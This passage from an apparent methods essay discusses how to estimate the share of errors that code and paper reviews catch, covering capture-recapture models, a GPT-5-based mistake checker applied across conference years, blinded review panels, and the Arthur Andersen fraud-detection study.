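The method comes from biology, where researchers mark captured animals, release them and count how many turn up in the next catch. El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999), in *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, tested versions of it for software. They cite a literature review that found inspections catch 57% of defects on average, so the 60% in the example is realistic. The formula divides by zero if the two lists have no errors in common. El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a version by Chapman that avoids this by adding one to each count and subtracting one from the result. It gives 99 errors for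 the first period of the example.

Audits need large samples too. With 50 audited errors in each period, a fall from 60% to 40% would be statistically significant only about half the time. For an 80% chance of a significant result, the auditor would have to find about 97 errors in each period, the same number a seeded test needs. Finding real errors usually takes more work than planting them, since an expert has to check the work from scratch and somebody has to decide whether each disputed finding is an error.

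The formula assumes that the auditor is no more likely to find an error the reviewers caught than one they missed. In practice the auditor is more likely to, because some errors are easier for everyone to find. Suppose a sample contains 50 easy errors and 50 hard ones, and that the reviewers and the auditor each find 90% of the easy ones and 10% of the hard ones. Each finds 50 errors, and both find about 41 of the same ones. The formula then gives an estimate of 61 errors instead of 100, and a catch rate of 82% instead of 50%.

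The estimate can also miss a decline. If the reviewers stop finding any hard errors, the estimated rate drops only from 82% to 81%, because the auditor finds so few hard errors that the overlap barely changes.

El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated two capable inspectors reading a document with 30 errors. When all the errors were easy to find, the formula's median estimate was 29. It fell to 21 when 10 were hard and to 13 when 20 were hard. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) found the same problem in data from real inspections of requirements documents, where estimates from fewer than four inspectors were inaccurate and often much too low. Briand and colleagues recommend a method that allows for some errors being harder to find than others, but a company that uses it has to pay for several independent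 readings of each document.

Reviewers and auditors who use the same AI tool will share its blind spots, which makes the estimate even more optimistic. Giving the auditor a different tool should help, since Litvak found that different AI systems missed partly different errors. But all of the systems missed the same seven omissions, so comparing them could not have revealed those.

Reviewers who know about an audit may behave differently. If the organisation draws the sample only after the reviews are finished, reviewers can't save their effort for the work the auditor will see, but they may still check everything more carefully. Bodkin and colleagues expect their proposed audits of researchers' understanding to have this effect, and cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more. This would be a real improvement in checking, but the first audit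 could then give a better result than reviewers would have achieved the year before.

### Using the same tool on old and new work

A change in the auditor can also change the reviewers' estimated catch rate. In the example with easy and hard errors, suppose the auditor gets a better tool and finds half of the hard errors instead of a tenth. The estimate drops from 82% to 61%, although the reviewers are working as before. The new figure is closer to the truth, but an analyst who compared the two could wrongly conclude that the reviewers had got worse.

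To avoid this, an analyst can run the same tool over work from both periods. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes a checker, based on the AI model GPT-5, that looked for objective mistakes in published AI papers. The average number it found per paper rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025 at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and from 4.1 in 2018 to 5.2 in 2025 at ICLR, another AI conference. Human experts examined 316 of the mistakes it flagged and confirmed 263, or 83%.

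Because the same checker read all the papers, a better tool can't explain the rise. False alarms are also unlikely to explain all of it. If 83% of the mistakes flagged in the 2021 NeurIPS papers were real, that share would have had to fall to about 54% in the 2025 papers for false alarms to explain the whole rise. But the figures don't show why more mistakes reached publication. Authors may be making more of them, peer reviewers may be catching fewer, or papers may have become longer.

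Running the tool on work both before and after review would help measure how many errors review removes. Suppose that in 2024 it finds 10 errors per 100 code changes before review and 4 in the same changes after review, and that in 2026 it finds 15 before and 9 after. Then more errors are reaching reviewers, and the share that review removes has dropped from 60% to 40%.

That drop could mean that reviewers are less careful or that the errors are harder to see. To find out which, the company can give a random mixture of 2024 and 2026 changes, as submitted and without dates, to one panel of reviewers who spend the same time on each. The table shows the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch:

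| | 2024 work | 2026 work |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary review at the time | 60% | 40% |
| Panel, if ordinary reviewers have become less careful | 60% | 60% |
| Panel, if the errors have become harder to see | 60% | 40% |

The panel separates the two explanations because the same people check both cohorts at the same time. Existing records can't provide this comparison, which also avoids the age-period-cohort problem. Harder errors may still result from using AI.

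The comparison is fair only if the panel knows as much about the old work as about the new. Reviewers may have forgotten how the 2024 system worked, or may remember a bug because it caused an outage. An AI model could replace the panel if the company can keep running exactly the same version, but its training data may have included information about the older bugs. Neither the tool nor the panel will reveal anything about errors that the tool can't recognise.

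### What the collapse of Arthur Andersen revealed

Sometimes an outside event sharply increases scrutiny of one group and affects a similar group much less. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023) used such an event in *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* to estimate how much corporate fraud normally goes undetected. Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms in the United States, audited about a fifth of the country's large listed companies. It collapsed after fraud at one of its clients, the energy company Enron, became public in late 2001. Its other clients had to find new auditors. Those auditors, journalists and investors betting on a fall in share prices all had good reason to look for fraud at these companies.

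Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other large companies. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and was discovered between then and the end of 2003. Nobody had expected Andersen to collapse, so companies could not have behaved better in anticipation of the extra scrutiny.

If fraud was equally common in both groups, and the extra scrutiny exposed all of it among Andersen's former clients, then:

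share of fraud normally detected = share of other companies exposed / share of former Andersen clients exposed

For example, if 9% of the former clients and 3% of the other companies were exposed, people would normally detect one third of fraud. The actual best estimate is also one third, with a 95% confidence interval from 24% to 45%. It combines frauds that auditors revealed with corrections to published accounts, the two measures that best suit the method. Two broader measures gave 47% and 52%. Most of the cases were allegations that companies settled out of court, so "fraud" here does not mean that a court found intent.

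Dyck and colleagues tested the first assumption in two ways. On eight measures of misconduct or its warning signs from 1998 to 2000, they found no evidence that Andersen's clients were worse than other companies. From 2004 to 2006, when the extra scrutiny had presumably faded, frauds were again exposed at similar rates in the two groups. This also suggests that the scrutiny uncovered frauds that would otherwise have stayed hidden. If it had only exposed them sooner, Andersen's former clients should have had fewer left to find afterwards.

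The second assumption is almost certainly too strong, as Dyck and colleagues acknowledge. If the extra scrutiny exposed only 80% of the fraud among former clients, people would normally detect about 27% of fraud, not 33%. The Enron scandal probably also led people to look harder at companies that Andersen had never audited, which would also make the estimate too high. One third is therefore best read as an upper limit. The 2014 draft by Dyck, Morse and Zingales, *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, put the share at one quarter, still within the published range.

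We can't infer much about software or science from this figure, because people try to hide fraud, while most programmers don't try to hide bugs. But a company could use the same design on its own code by choosing a tenth of its modules at random, searching them intensively for three months, and counting the errors it finds that were made before the search began. Choosing at random would make the first assumption much safer than it was for Andersen's clients. If the search finds 10 errors per module and ordinary checking finds 2 per module in the rest of the code over the same months, ordinary checking finds at most a fifth of the errors in that time.

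One search of this kind measures the level of checking at only one point in time. To detect a decline, the company would have to repeat the search in later years with the same tools and effort, on modules it had not searched before.
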